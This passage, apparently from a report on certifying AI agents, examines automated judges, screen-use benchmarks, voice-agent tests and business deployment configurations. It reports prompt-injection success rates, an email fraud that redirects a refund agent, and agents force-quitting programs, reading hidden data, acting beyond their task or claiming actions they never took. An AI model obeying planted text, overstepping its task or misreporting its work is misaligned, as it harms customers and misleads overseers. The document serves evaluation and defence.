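Small differences in specificity matter because most runs contain no failure. If a judge with 95% specificity reports a 5% failure rate, false alarms alone could account for all of it, and the agent might never have failed. An automated judge can therefore make an agent look either better or worse than it is.

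METR's adjustment for strict maintainers is a simple case of the same correction. Maintainers accepted 68% of the human-written changes, so METR divides a raw acceptance rate of 34% by 0.68 to get 50%. Using that figure to estimate how many changes are good enough assumes that maintainers never accept a bad one. If they accepted 5% of the bad changes, the estimate would be 46%.

To measure a judge's error rates, people have to grade a sample of the same runs. Suppose they grade 250 randomly chosen runs of the refund agent, the judge grades an unlimited number, and the judge's rates are found to be 80% and 98%. Under the variance formula that Lee, Zeng and colleagues use, the corrected estimate of 3.8% has a 95% margin of error of about 2.5 percentage points. With only the 250 human grades, the certifier would have had a margin of 2.4 points. The unlimited automated grades add nothing in this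 example because uncertainty about the judge's errors offsets the benefit of the extra runs.

A method called PPI++ would use the same grades to reduce the margin to about 1.7 points. It starts with the failure rate that people found in the sample, then adjusts it based on the difference between the judge's failure rate on all the runs and its rate on the sample. The older formula has the advantage that testers can add known failures to the sample to measure sensitivity, as long as the judge makes errors at the same rates in the sample as in the full test.

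An automated judge's error rates can easily differ between the models it grades. In *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, Fiedler (2026) had automated judges grade two models' answers to exam questions. Fiedler scored each judge by sensitivity plus specificity minus 1, which is 0 for a judge that guesses and 1 for a perfect one. On biology questions, one judge scored 0.38 on one model's answers and only 0.09 on the other's. When Fiedler corrected both models' results with the same error rates, one comparison gave a confident but wrong result about which model was better. Fiedler recommends measuring a judge's errors separately for each model before assuming they are the same.

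The same mistake could affect a certificate that covers several interfaces. Suppose a certifier measures a sensitivity of 80% on typed conversations, but the judge catches only 30% of failures on phone calls. Its specificity is 98% on both. If the judge flags 5% of calls, a correction based on the typed conversations would put the failure rate for calls at 3.8%, when the real rate is 10.7%. The corrected figure would be less accurate than the raw 5%, even though it would look more careful.

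### Asking the judge narrower questions

Testers can also try to reduce the judge's errors by giving it less to decide. The organizers of the joint exercise first gave their judges a list of ways to fail, but the judges sometimes flagged runs that had ended well, so the organizers rewrote the instructions to define both passes and failures for each type of task. France's institute noticed that the judges also had to work out whether each task was malicious, which the testers already knew, and tried a version without that question. Removing the question would have prevented the judges' first mistake in the stolen-accounts task.

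*Black-Box Red Teaming of Agentic AI* (Kumar, Birur and colleagues, 2026) broke the grading down further, into five to seven yes-or-no questions for each category of risk, such as whether the agent had disclosed personal information without authorization. The researchers, who work for Enkrypt AI, a company with a commercial interest in such tests, also graded 200 responses per system by hand. The automated judge agreed strongly with them on the clearest failures and less well on borderline cases. This is encouraging, but it doesn't show how much the narrow questions helped. Measuring that would require the same judge to grade the same responses using a broad question.

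Narrow grading questions can also fail to measure what the tester wanted to know. For example, an agent may pass a check that it reads every amount back to the caller, yet still pay the wrong caller. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science advises evaluators to decide explicitly whether automated grading suits their purpose, and to check the automated scores against human judgements on a representative sample.

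That sample has to include runs the judge passed. Kumar and colleagues also had people review the judge's high-risk findings, which removes false alarms but can't recover the failures it missed. In the example with 1,000 refund runs, the judge passed 950. If its sensitivity was 30%, about 8% of those passed runs were failures, and a person who graded 50 of them at random would have a 98% chance of finding at least one. At a sensitivity of 80%, the chance would be about 33%. Fifty careful reviews can therefore expose a very weak judge. People reviewing phone calls would need to listen to the recordings, because transcripts can contain errors. If the transcription software writes "fifty" when the customer said "fifteen", a $50 refund looks correct to anyone who reads only the transcript.

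## Testing agents that operate graphical interfaces

A graphical-interface agent also leaves a recording of its work, as a series of screenshots and a list of clicks and keystrokes. The best-known automated tests of these agents check the end state instead of grading the recording.

### One test from start to finish

OSWorld, a benchmark from XLANG Lab at the University of Hong Kong, is a common model for such tests. Each task in *OSWorld* has a set starting state and its own checking script. A similar test of the refund agent, working in the retailer's old back-office program, would go like this:

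1. The tester restores a virtual machine, which is a simulated computer with a saved state. The back-office program is open, and the order list shows the same orders in the same rows as in every earlier run.
2. The test harness gives the agent its task, "Refund $150 on order 1182."
3. The harness sends the agent a screenshot, and the agent replies with an action, such as a click at a certain point. The harness performs the click, waits, takes another screenshot and saves everything. This repeats until the agent reports that it has finished or runs out of steps.
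4. A script reads the program's database. If order 1182 shows a refund of $150, the agent passes.

Like other end-state checks, the script in step 4 would not detect that the agent had first opened a stranger's record. It would also pass an agent that left a customer's card details on a screen that other staff could see, or one that refunded the order in the row below, noticed the mistake and reversed it, although the wrong customer may already have been emailed about the refund. The recording shows all three mistakes, but somebody has to watch it to find them.

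Willison (2026), in *Claude Fable is relentlessly proactive*, describes asking Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 why a web page had an unwanted scrollbar, leaving the room, and returning to find the agent opening windows in Firefox and then Safari. Willison hadn't told it to control a browser. The agent caused no harm, but a test that checked only whether it explained the scrollbar would not have detected that it opened browser windows.

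*OSWorld 2.0* (2026), by XLANG Lab and collaborators, presents a harder successor to the benchmark. It adds eight checks on some tasks for side effects such as leaked passwords, full disks, damaged documents and weakened security settings. In one task, the agent published a software project with a secret key in one of its files. In another, it had about 398 MB of disk space left and downloaded 372 MB of audio, which filled the disk.

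These checks still look mostly at what the agent leaves behind. To see what else the agents did, the researchers reviewed recordings of two models, GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7, on all 108 tasks. In 72 of the 216 recordings (33%), the agent bypassed the visible interface, for example by force-quitting a program or changing system settings. In 30 (14%), it read data that the application hides from users. Some of this is probably harmless on a test machine, but on the retailer's computer, force-quitting the back-office program could destroy a clerk's unsaved work.

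### Why interface tests break

Graphical interfaces were hard to test long before agents used them. Tools such as Selenium and Playwright replay a script of clicks and keystrokes in a browser, and the script usually identifies each button by its label or its place in the page's code. If a designer moves the button, the test can fail even though the program works. If the page loads slowly, the script may click before the button exists, so the same test can fail on one run and pass on the next. UiPath, an office automation company, lists layout changes, random pop-ups and background events as reasons why scores on many agent benchmarks vary between runs.

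Unlike a script, an agent can find a button that has moved. But the tester's script still has to anticipate what the agent will do, and Ahmed, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *SpecOps*, point out that a slightly different sequence of actions can crash the script. They also explain that much of the work has stayed manual because the tools automate the clicking, while people still have to invent the scenarios, prepare the data and interpret the results.

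That preparation takes a lot of time. Ahmed and colleagues put the work of building OSWorld's 369 tasks at more than 1,800 person-hours, or about five hours per task. If we assume that a person can click through a refund and check the result in ten minutes, a test that takes five hours to build only makes up that time on its 30th run, and a redesign of the program may force the tester to rebuild it before then. Under those conditions, testing by hand is a sensible choice for a small team.

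Testers can make results more consistent by freezing the environment, but this hides some real failures. For example, a new order might arrive at the top of the retailer's list just after the agent takes its screenshot. Every row then moves down by one, and the agent clicks the wrong order. A virtual machine with a fixed order list would never produce this failure. *OSWorld 2.0* has six tasks in which the screen changes between the agent's screenshot and its click. In one, the agent has to close a pop-up that keeps moving, and it clicks where the pop-up used to be.

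### Whether the tests measure screen use

Agents can complete many tasks in OSWorld, a test of screen use, with little or no use of the screen, so a high score may overstate how well they use it. At Epoch AI, one reviewer categorized all 361 tasks that evaluators normally use, and another checked a random sample. About 15% of the tasks need only a terminal, where the user types commands instead of clicking. In a further 30%, the agent can replace much of the clicking with a short program. For example, an agent can fill a spreadsheet's blank cells with the value above by running a few lines of Python on the file. The checking script accepts this because the final spreadsheet is correct.

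An agent that edits files directly can't click the wrong row, so its OSWorld score may overstate how well it uses a screen. This matters to a certifier because the refund agent may have to work in a back-office program that can only be used through the screen. In that case, part of its score could come from a skill it can't use at work.

Epoch AI also found serious errors in about 10% of the tasks, a rate it considers normal for AI benchmarks. Some errors made the test too strict. One task asked for rental cars from the 10th to the 11th of the month without giving a time, but the script required noon on both days. Other errors made the test too lenient. When a user asked to "zoom out a little bit", the script accepted any reduction, even to an unreadable 10%. About another 10% of the tasks depended on live websites, so their difficulty could change suddenly.

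XLANG Lab had already revised most of the tasks by then, as it announced in *Introducing OSWorld-Verified* (2025), and Epoch AI counted changes to a further 10% afterwards. Because of these corrections, a rise in scores may come from easier or fairer tasks as well as better agents. By August 2026, the top agent on Yutori's *OSWorld-Verified Leaderboard* had reached 90.2%. Claude Fable 5 had 86.0% in a category that excludes agents with an extra channel for running code. If around 10% of the tasks are still faulty, differences between scores at this level are very weak evidence that one agent is better than another.

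*OSWorld 2.0* replaces these short tasks with 108 long ones, which take a skilled person a median of about 1.6 hours. Its designers wanted it to test mainly screen use, but they found that GPT-5.5 made meaningful use of visible clicking and typing in only 29 tasks, while it used code, files or hidden interfaces in 103. Claude Opus 4.7 made meaningful use of clicking and typing in 87 tasks and used the other methods in 82. (GPT-5.5 did the labelling, and people verified it.) The problem that Epoch AI found therefore remains in the newer benchmark, though its size depends on the agent.

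The designers did more to check the grading. Two people completed each task independently, and the designers ran several agents on it to look for loopholes. Model-based judging accounts for only 11.5% of the total score. On a sample of states from 20 tasks, the four models tried as judges agreed with human graders on 93% to 98.5% of decisions. They agreed with humans more often than the judges in the government institutes' joint exercise did, probably because the four models answered narrow yes-or-no questions.

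Scores have risen fast since June 2026, when the best agent completed 20.6% of the tasks. Snorkel AI, which helped build the benchmark, now lists 44.3% for Claude Opus 5 on its *OSWorld 2.0* page. Steel.dev, which tracks published scores, lists 31.4% for a Snorkel run of the same model. Steel.dev warns that the June and August versions of the benchmark differ in tasks and grading, and that companies use different subsets and settings, so a buyer should check these details before comparing two figures.

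Many companies instead feature the partial score, which gives credit for each of the roughly 27 checkpoints in a task. Opus 5's partial score on Snorkel's page is 77.7%. Partial credit helps researchers track progress, but it measures safety poorly. If the refund agent looked up the order, read the policy, filled in 24 other fields correctly and paid the wrong person, it would score 26 out of 27, or 96%.

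### Using agents to test agents

Ahmed and colleagues built SpecOps to automate the parts of testing that people still do by hand. It divides the job into four stages and gives each to one or two specialized agents, all running on Claude 3.7 Sonnet.

In the first stage, one agent writes a test and another looks for holes in it. For instance, the first proposed asking an email agent to reply to David with the "Q3 projections", and the second noticed that the projections didn't exist and added them to the setup. In the second stage, an agent prepares the environment by sending David's email to a real Gmail account. In the third, an agent opens the product under test, types the request and captures the screen whenever it changes. In the last stage, one agent inspects the mailbox and another compares all the evidence with the expected result. In this example, it found that the reply was signed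 "[your name]", an error that a check for an email to David mentioning the projections would have missed.

Ahmed and colleagues ran 99 tests on five products, one test per selected feature, and people checked the bug reports. They compared SpecOps with two simpler methods. In the first, a language model wrote a complete test script in advance. These scripts delivered the request to the product in only 49.5% of tests and found 13 real bugs, with 58 false alarms. The second used AutoGPT, a general-purpose agent, which delivered the request in 11% of tests and reported no bugs. When one product failed to back up a folder, AutoGPT tried to make the backup itself. SpecOps delivered every request and found 164 real bugs, with 15 false alarms.

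The average cost was about $0.73 per test, and a test took less than eight minutes. But the five products were not equally difficult. Three handled email through a browser or desktop, one worked on files from a command line, and one was a chatbot that answered questions about company policy and staff records. Splitting the results along those lines gives a less even picture:

| Products | Tests | Real bugs found | Bugs missed | False alarms | Cost per test |
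|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Three email agents | 50 | 128 | 26 | 8 | $1.14 |
| File agent and staff chatbot | 49 | 36 | 0 | 7 | $0.29 |

All the missed bugs were in the email agents, and testing them cost about four times as much. This is what we would expect from the earlier ratings of the refund agent's routes, although the tasks differed as well as the interfaces. The 26 missed bugs include only those that people could see in the recordings, and nobody knows how many bugs the tests never triggered.

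At $1.14 each, the 149 runs needed in the surname example would cost about $170, compared with $2,235 for human testers at the assumed $15 per run. An automated tester can therefore make screen tests affordable, though still more expensive than text tests. But Ahmed and colleagues ran each test only once, so they could easily have missed intermittent failures. They also looked for functional bugs and didn't attack the products. A certifier could use SpecOps to learn that the refund agent sends unfinished emails, but would need different tests to learn whether a fraudster can redirect it.

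Working with real applications also limits what the tester can set up. SpecOps could change the Gmail account beforehand only by sending it new messages, so it couldn't backdate one. A tester with the same limitation couldn't create an order old enough to test the retailer's 30-day limit.

### Mock applications and screen sizes

For its benchmark UI-CUBE, UiPath built imitations of business applications, including Salesforce and Workday, that a tester can reset to exactly the same state. Each imitation took 2,000 to 4,000 lines of code. A program judges the agent's work by checking the application's internal data, because UiPath considers language models too unreliable as judges. UI-CUBE has 136 simple tasks, such as choosing a date from a calendar, and 90 complex ones, such as filing an expense report with receipts.

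| | Simple tasks | Complex tasks |
|---|---|---|
| People new to the applications | 97.9% | 61.2% |
| UiPath's agent, using GPT-5 | 84.8% | 17.4% |
| OpenAI's computer-use preview | 70.3% | 10.4% |
| Claude Computer Use 4.0 | 66.7% | 8.7% |

UiPath sells the agent that ranked first, and all the models are now several generations old, so the success rates are weak evidence about current agents. The effect of screen resolution is a more lasting result. UiPath ran every task at three resolutions, and Claude's success on simple tasks fell from 89% at 1024 × 768 to 37.5% at 4K. The agents often picked a point slightly off the target, and this happened more at high resolutions. The refund agent could select the wrong customer's row this way. If a certifier tests it on a laptop-sized screen but the retailer's clerks use large monitors, the test doesn't cover the setup in use.

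UI-CUBE checks the end state, as OSWorld does, while SpecOps can also detect events during the run, though some of its verdicts are wrong. A tester could combine the two approaches by running the refund agent in a resettable copy of the back-office program, checking the payment records with code, and having a model look through the screenshots for stray clicks.

### Which safety risks have automated tests

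Most of these benchmarks measure whether agents succeed at ordinary work. The best sources on deliberate attacks and misuse are system cards, the reports that AI developers publish about their tests of a new model. In Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, released in September, the chapter on agent safety has two parts. One covers malicious use, including harmful requests to an agent that controls a computer. The other covers prompt injection, with separate tests for coding, computer use and browser use. OSWorld 2.0 appears in the capabilities chapter.

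| Risk on the screen | Automated test |
|---|---|
| The agent carries out a user's harmful request | Yes, in Anthropic's tests of malicious computer use |
| The agent obeys text that an attacker planted on the screen | Yes, in Anthropic's tests of computer and browser use |
| The agent changes the wrong record | Yes, if the tester programs a check for that record |
| The agent leaks a password, damages files or weakens security | Partly, in *OSWorld 2.0*'s eight checks |
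| The agent bypasses the interface or force-quits programs | Partly, in *OSWorld 2.0*'s review of recordings |
| The agent opens private records it doesn't need | None of the eight checks covers it |
| The agent does something irreversible, then hides or undoes the visible part | None of the eight checks covers it |

The injection tests show why screen use needs its own tests. VentureBeat reports figures from Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026. In a restricted coding environment, an attack failed in all 200 attempts. In a graphical interface, it succeeded 17.8% of the time on the first attempt without safeguards. After 200 attempts, it had succeeded in 78.6% of cases without safeguards and 57.1% with them. A certifier who tested only the coding environment would have missed this vulnerability.

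The same figures show that repeated attempts aren't independent. If every attempt had a 17.8% chance, at least one of 200 attempts would succeed almost every time, not 78.6% of the time. The attack evidently fails in some situations however often the attacker tries, and succeeds quickly in others. A tester therefore learns more from trying a new situation than from repeating the attack in the same one.

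Later in 2026, Anthropic reported much better results. According to The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection*, no attack on Claude Opus 5 as a browser agent succeeded in 129 scenarios. That is still compatible with a success rate of up to about 2.3%, and even this limit holds only if the scenarios resemble what real attackers will try. On a broader injection test by the security firm Gray Swan, attackers succeeded 2.0% of the time within 15 attempts, down from 5.5% for Opus 4.8. *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reviews the system card for the most recent Claude models, which came out in November 2026. The section numbers in the review suggest that Anthropic has kept the same division between misuse and injection.

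### Where the gap is closing

At least one major developer now tests prompt injection separately for screen use and publishes the results, even though screen tests cost more than text tests. This is evidence that cost alone does not determine what gets tested. The severity of prompt injection is a better explanation, although it also helps that testers can easily check whether an attack succeeded.

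For ordinary bugs, the gap is closing mainly because the tools have become cheaper. Long workflows are an exception. In *OSWorld 2.0*, one attempt at a task cost about $25 with GPT-5.5 and $72 with Claude Opus 4.8, so repeating a task 149 times would cost roughly $3,800 or $10,800. Because this is the cost of running the agent itself, cheaper models would reduce it but a better test harness wouldn't.

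Accidents that leave no trace in the final state have received the least attention, though some would be fairly easy to test for. *OSWorld 2.0* planted fake passwords and checked whether they leaked. A tester of the refund agent could plant customer records that the agent has no reason to open, and flag every run in which it opens one. The back-office program would only need to log who views which record.

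## Testing agents that speak

An agent that speaks leaves an audio recording instead of the screenshots left by an agent that works on a screen. Testers often transcribe the recording before grading it, which removes evidence of much that can go wrong on a phone call. The agent's design determines what else they can inspect.

### Two designs

The older design, called a cascade, chains three programs. Speech recognition turns the caller's words into text. A language model reads the text, calls tools and writes a reply, which speech synthesis reads aloud. A tester can read the text passed between the stages. If the refund agent pays the wrong amount, the tester can see whether the speech recognition wrote "fifty" for "fifteen" or the language model misused the right number.

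A speech-to-speech model takes in audio and produces audio directly, with no text in between. *EVA-Bench* (Bogavelli, Gauthier Melançon and colleagues, 2026) therefore transcribes the model's speech afterwards and grades the transcript. The tester can still hear both sides of the call and see which tools the agent used, but can't see how the model interpreted what the caller said. In a hybrid design, the model takes in audio directly but writes its reply as text, so the tester can read only the reply.

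Some newer systems instead split the work between two models. OpenAI's *Build more natural voice experiences with GPT‑Live‑1 in the API* (2026) describes a voice model that listens and speaks at the same time and passes harder reasoning and tool calls to a text model. Testers can also check this handover for errors, because the voice model may recognize a request correctly but pass on the wrong one.

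### A refund that passes on paper

| Risk on the phone | Why a transcript hides it | What would reveal it |
|---|---|---|
| Misheard names and amounts | It shows what the software recognised, not what the caller said | The caller's script or the recording |
| Interruptions | It puts overlapping speech in sequence | A timed recording of both speakers, plus payment records |
| Accents and noise | It contains only words | The same task with different voices and sounds |
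| Impatient or cold tone | It contains only words | A listener |
| Delay | It usually leaves out pauses | Timestamps |
| False claims about completed actions | It contains the claim but not the payment | Tool calls and payment records |
| Too much to remember | A reader can look back, but a caller can't | A listener, or a check on the length of replies |

Suppose a customer beside a busy road phones to ask for fifteen dollars back on a chipped mug. The refund agent is a cascade, and its speech recognition transcribes the amount as "fifty". The agent asks, "Fifty dollars back on order 1182, is that right?" The customer hears "fifteen" over the traffic and agrees. The agent pays $50, is silent for seven seconds, and then gives the reference number B7D2, which its synthetic voice pronounces as P7D2. In the transcript, the agent repeats the amount, waits for consent, pays the agreed amount and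 gives the right reference number.

An automated judge that reads only the transcript would pass this call, and so would an end-state check that takes the expected amount from the transcript. A check that takes the expected amount from the caller's script would fail it, because the scripted amount is $15. Simulated calls have this advantage over logs of real ones because the tester knows what the caller meant to say.

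OpenAI's guide to evaluating GPT-Live recommends following a request through the whole system. The tester checks what the caller asked for, what work the voice model delegated, which tools ran, what state the tools left behind and what the agent then told the caller. In one example, a caller asks for a table on "August 7—sorry, August 6". To pass, the agent must create exactly one reservation, for August 6, and confirm it only after the booking tool has succeeded.

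Few published evaluations check this much. In *Evaluating Real-Time Voice Agents*, Negi, Rawat and Jain (2026) found that only 13 of 91 evaluations checked the final state or a record of executed actions. The true number may be higher, because they counted only what each paper stated explicitly. They also warn that an agent can stop speaking without stopping an action in progress. If a customer says "wait, no", the refund agent may fall silent and still send the money. They examined three published reports on voice systems in detail, and none measured the state of the task after an interruption.

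### Simulated calls between two machines

Bogavelli and colleagues at the software company ServiceNow released EVA-Bench in May 2026. It replaces the human caller with a simulated one. Each of its 213 scenarios gives the caller a goal, a personality and rules for answering the agent's questions. For example, a caller might want to rebook a flight, but only onto one that leaves before 10 p.m. The caller and the agent talk over live audio, while the agent's tools change records in a mock database.

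A caller that strays from its goal could make a good agent fail, so the researchers checked the callers in two ways. Seven people reviewed 50 conversations and judged whether the caller was plausible, sounded human and stuck to its goal. All 50 passed. During testing, automated judges check each caller's behaviour and speech, and the system repeats any call in which the caller went wrong. Across four agents, it repeated 12% of the trials.

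A call passes on accuracy if the database ends in exactly the right state, the agent stays sufficiently faithful to its instructions and the facts, and it pronounces names, codes and amounts correctly. It passes on experience if the agent speaks at the right times, makes progress and keeps its replies short enough to follow. Failing any one check means failing accuracy or experience as a whole, so a call with a wrong refund fails on accuracy even if the conversation was polite.

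None of the 12 agents passed more than half of its calls on both dimensions. GPT-Realtime-1.5, a speech-to-speech model, came closest, with 47% on accuracy and 57% on experience. A cascade built on GPT-5.4 had the highest accuracy, 50%, but passed less than 1% of calls on experience, mainly because of poor timing.

The researchers ran each scenario five times, and the results varied widely between runs. The GPT-5.4 cascade passed on accuracy at least once in 81% of scenarios, but its estimated chance of passing all five runs of a scenario averaged 22%. A certifier that let a vendor repeat failed calls until one passed could report an 81% pass rate for an agent that fails half the time.

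Cascades give testers more to inspect than speech-to-speech models do, but accents and noise hurt their performance more. A French accent lowered the cascades' task completion by 10 percentage points on average, as did coffee-shop noise. Together they lowered it by 19 points, while the speech-to-speech models stayed within 5 points of their usual average. But the researchers used only one French-accented voice, so some of the effect may come from that voice rather than the accent. The simulated callers also spoke only English and did not systematically interrupt, so two common difficulties remain largely untested.

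### The same tasks by text and by voice

*τ-Voice* (Ray, Dhandhania and colleagues, 2026) tested voice agents on 278 customer-service tasks from earlier tests of text agents, with the same tools, policies and checks of the final database. In the "clean" condition, simulated callers had American accents and never interrupted. The "realistic" condition added other accents, noise, dropped audio and interruptions.

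| Agent | Tasks completed |
|---|---|
| GPT-5 by text | 85% |
| GPT-4.1 by text | 54% |
| Three voice agents, clean condition | 31–51% |
| Three voice agents, realistic condition | 26–38% |

The gap between 85% and 51% overstates the effect of speech, because the voice agents ran on different models and GPT-5 can reason at length before it answers. GPT-4.1, which doesn't reason this way, was only 3 points ahead of the best voice agent in the clean condition and 16 points ahead in the realistic one. Salesforce's *Benchmarking Voice and Text Agents for Enterprise Workflows* reports a smaller drop of 5–8% for voice, using older models. Its test software adds speech recognition and synthesis to a language model, so it can use the same model for text and voice, which may explain the smaller drop.

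Ray and colleagues had people review 91 failed calls. The reviewers traced the first serious error to the agent in 77 calls and to the simulated caller in 14. Agents often got names and email addresses wrong even when the caller spelled them letter by letter, so they could not verify the customer and the rest of the task stalled. One agent said, "I've updated your shipping address", without having called any tool.

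In a separate trial on retail tasks, other accents lowered the score of xAI's agent by 18 points and Google's by only 1. A certifier therefore can't assume that accent results for one vendor's agent apply to another's.

Voice agents have improved quickly since then. Sierra's *𝜏-voice*, an update from the company behind the benchmark, reports that the best voice score rose from 30% in August 2025 to 67% in April 2026. The April score is about 79% of what the best text agents achieve on the same tasks.

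### Commercial testing tools against human raters

Companies also sell tools that place simulated calls and grade them. *Testing the Testers* (Andrés, Fedorov and colleagues, 2025) compared three of these tools: Evalion, Coval and Cekura. Evalion ranked first, and three of the five researchers work for the company.

Each tool called the same customer-support agent for a financial-services product in 45 test cases, which combined 15 situations with three personalities. One personality, Olivia, was blunt and easily frustrated. Ten people compared each pair of recordings without knowing which tool had made them, and gave a total of 21,600 answers to questions about how natural the caller sounded and how well it followed its instructions. On a scale from 0 to 100, Evalion's callers scored 61, Coval's 49 and Cekura's 43.

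The researchers then tested the grading on 60 calls. People listened to the recordings and answered questions such as whether the agent had ended the call properly, and the majority answer counted as correct. Evalion matched the majority answer 86.7% of the time, Cekura 75.7% and Coval 62.7%.

Like any agreement rate, these figures mean little when most of the correct answers are the same. On each yes-or-no question, between 76.7% and 95% of the correct answers were positive, so a program that always answered positively would have beaten both Cekura and Coval. Evalion's other published figures suggest that it would have scored about 85%, nearly as high as Evalion.

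The tools also received only transcripts, while the people had to listen to at least 80% of each recording. The study therefore couldn't show whether the tools detect an impatient voice or a long silence. The comparison of callers cost about $2,500, so a buyer can check a testing tool against people at moderate cost.

### Which voice risks have affordable tests

Simulated phone calls are now fairly cheap. OpenAI charges $0.05 per minute for GPT-Live-1's voice layer, so a three-minute call with one copy as the agent and another as the caller costs 30 cents, plus the cost of the models behind them. The 149 runs in the surname example would cost about $45 in voice charges, compared with $2,235 for human testers. ServiceNow, Sierra and OpenAI all publish their test software, so a certifier doesn't have to build a harness from scratch. This fall in price is close to the sudden drop that could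 show whether expense had kept phone tests out of certificates.

Affordable automated tests exist for wrong amounts, duplicate payments and false claims about completed actions. A program can compare the caller's script with the tool calls and payment records, then check what the agent told the caller. Delays and interruptions are also easy to measure from a timed recording, though the scores need checking. In OpenAI's sample call, the software gave the agent a 75% response rate because it counted the caller's goodbye as two chances to respond.

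EVA-Bench uses a model to check the audio of the agent's speech for mispronounced codes and amounts. The model's verdicts agreed with those of human linguists about as well as the linguists' verdicts agreed with each other.

Automated tests can check how an agent handles accents, but they mostly rely on synthetic voices. OpenAI strongly prefers recordings of real people, which a tester can make once and replay for every new version of an agent. But a recording can't answer the agent's questions, so OpenAI tests single requests with recordings and whole conversations with simulated callers.

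Judging tone still requires human listeners. τ-Voice doesn't score tone, and OpenAI recommends human reviewers for naturalness, pronunciation and pacing. Paying people to listen to calls costs much less than paying them to make the calls. In the comparison by Andrés and colleagues, paying one rater to assess a pair of recordings cost about $1.85. A certifier could therefore simulate thousands of calls and pay people to listen to a sample.

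Calls with more than two people are harder to test. If the customer's teenage son shouts "yes, do it" from the next room, the refund agent has to recognise that the speaker isn't the customer and can't approve the refund. Negi and colleagues found 26 evaluations that involved more than two participants, and only two of them checked the final state.

### Whether simulated callers represent real ones

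Simulated callers may each sound plausible but, as a group, differ from real customers, for instance because none of them loses patience, forgets the order number or lies. EVA-Bench's reviewers judged only whether each caller was plausible. Ray and colleagues acknowledge that their simulated caller is more patient than real people and has a perfect memory.

Studies of typed conversations have found similar differences. In *Lost in Simulation* (2026), simulated users included polite phrases in 39.2% of their messages, compared with 19.9% for human users. *Synthetic Users, Real Differences* (2026) found that simulated users made fewer grammatical errors, disclosed more information and were more easily satisfied, so tests with simulated users may make a chatbot look better than it is.

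*SWE-Together* (2026) reports a more encouraging result. Four people compared pairs of coding sessions, one with a real user and one with a simulated user, and tried to pick the real one. They picked the simulated user 46% of the time, which is statistically indistinguishable from guessing. But programmers typing instructions may be easier to imitate than angry customers on the phone.

How users are simulated also matters. In *Evaluating Customer Simulators* (2026), a small model trained to imitate customers produced fairly realistic conversations, while a larger model that had only been given instructions scored very low for realism. *Do Simulated Users Push Back Like Real Users?* (2026) cites evidence that changing only the simulator changes how often an agent succeeds. A test report should therefore name the simulator as well as the agent.

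Evidence from spoken calls is more limited. Artificial Analysis' *Announcing the Speech Agent Arena* (2026) describes a test in which paid participants call two unnamed agents about the same task and choose the one they prefer. In August 2026, their favorite was Google's Gemini 3.1 Flash Live at its minimal reasoning setting, but it completed only 74.6% of its tasks, compared with 94.7% for the most successful agent. Some conversations sounded successful even though the final tool call had failed, so callers' preferences can't replace a check of the records.

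Artificial Analysis' *语音到语音 AI 模型与服务商排行榜*, a ranking of speech models, reports results with both human and simulated callers. In late November 2026, Gemini 3.8 Live completed 93.2% of tasks with human callers and 30.1% with the simulated callers of τ-Voice 2.0. Grok Voice 3.0 completed 94.8% with human callers and 71.6% with simulated ones. The human callers probably had easier tasks, so these gaps don't measure the effect of simulation.

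The order of the models is a slightly better guide, but the rank correlation across the 20 models with both scores is only about 0.4. Some of the disagreement may be due to chance. In Artificial Analysis' *Speech Agent Arena Leaderboard*, the margin around one model's 81.7% success rate runs from 70.1% to 89.4%. To separate the effect of the caller from that of the task, a certifier could give the same refund scenarios to paid people and simulated callers, then compare the failures each group finds.

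## Testing agents built into business workflows

An agent built into business software works with whatever records and permissions its owner has connected, and often has no caller for a tester to imitate. The tester therefore has to test the configured deployment: the agent, its permissions, connected records, triggers and approval steps, and the people who act on its output. In *A Safety and Security Framework for Real-World Agentic Systems*, Ghosh, Simkin and colleagues (2025) argue that safety depends on how models, tools and data interact and is not a fixed attribute of the model. They add that failures involving several components are hard to reproduce or trace.

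### The same agent in two shops

Suppose a vendor sells the refund agent to two shops. A stranger who has seen a customer's order confirmation emails each shop, saying that the vase in order 1182 arrived broken, the old bank account is closed, and the $150 should go to a new one. The agent has the same weakness in both shops, because it accepts the story whenever such an email reaches it.

| Setting | First shop | Second shop |
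|---|---|---|
| Who can start a refund by email | Only the address on the order | Anyone |
| Where the money can go | Only the card that paid | Any account |
| Approval by a clerk | For refunds above $100 | Never |
| Result | No refund | The stranger receives $150 |

If the stranger forged the customer's address, the email would reach the agent in the first shop too. But a clerk would have to approve the refund, and the money would go to the real customer's card. An assessor who tried this fraud on the first shop would see it fail every time and would learn nothing about the second shop. An employee of the first shop could change all three settings in an afternoon without altering the model or its instructions.

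Approval steps depend on the people who carry them out. If the clerk at the first shop receives 150 requests a day and approves them unread, the approval step provides no protection. A tester can check for this by slipping in a bad request, though that tests the clerk as well as the agent. Employees also rely on what the agent writes. If it writes "identity confirmed" in the order notes without having checked, someone in the warehouse may send a replacement vase to a thief.

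### Why realistic tests are difficult

The most realistic test would use the shop's own records, but these contain customers' addresses and complaints, which the shop can't freely give to an outside tester. The agent's actions during such a test could also have effects that can't be undone, such as sending an email to a customer. So testers usually build a copy of the system with invented data, and the copy may lack the oddities that cause trouble in the original.

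Some harm also appears later, in a different system. Suppose the refund agent marks the broken vase as "returned". The stock system adds a vase to the inventory, the website sells it, and three weeks later a customer complains that nothing has arrived. A tester who checked the payment records on the first day would see a correct refund.

The number of configurations also grows quickly. The two shops differ in three settings. One has three options (a clerk approves no refunds, those above $100, or all of them), and the other two have two each. Two more yes-or-no settings, whether the agent can read every customer's orders and whether it updates the accounts, bring the total to 3 × 2 × 2 × 2 × 2 = 48 configurations. Running the 149 tests from the surname example in each would take 7,152 runs. At the assumed 5 cents per run, that would cost only about $358, but somebody would have to set up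 48 versions of the shop.

Software testers often save work by choosing configurations so that every pair of options occurs together at least once. Six are enough here:

| | Approval | Who can email | Orders it can read | Updates accounts | Money can go to |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | None | Customers | Sender's | No | Any account |
| 2 | None | Anyone | All | Yes | Original card |
| 3 | Above $100 | Customers | Sender's | Yes | Original card |
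| 4 | Above $100 | Anyone | All | No | Any account |
| 5 | All | Customers | All | No | Original card |
| 6 | All | Anyone | Sender's | Yes | Any account |

This plan would miss the fraud in the second shop, which is possible only when three options are combined: no approval, any sender and any account. Four of the 48 configurations combine them, but none of these six does. A tester who had thought of the fraud would add a seventh configuration to test for it.

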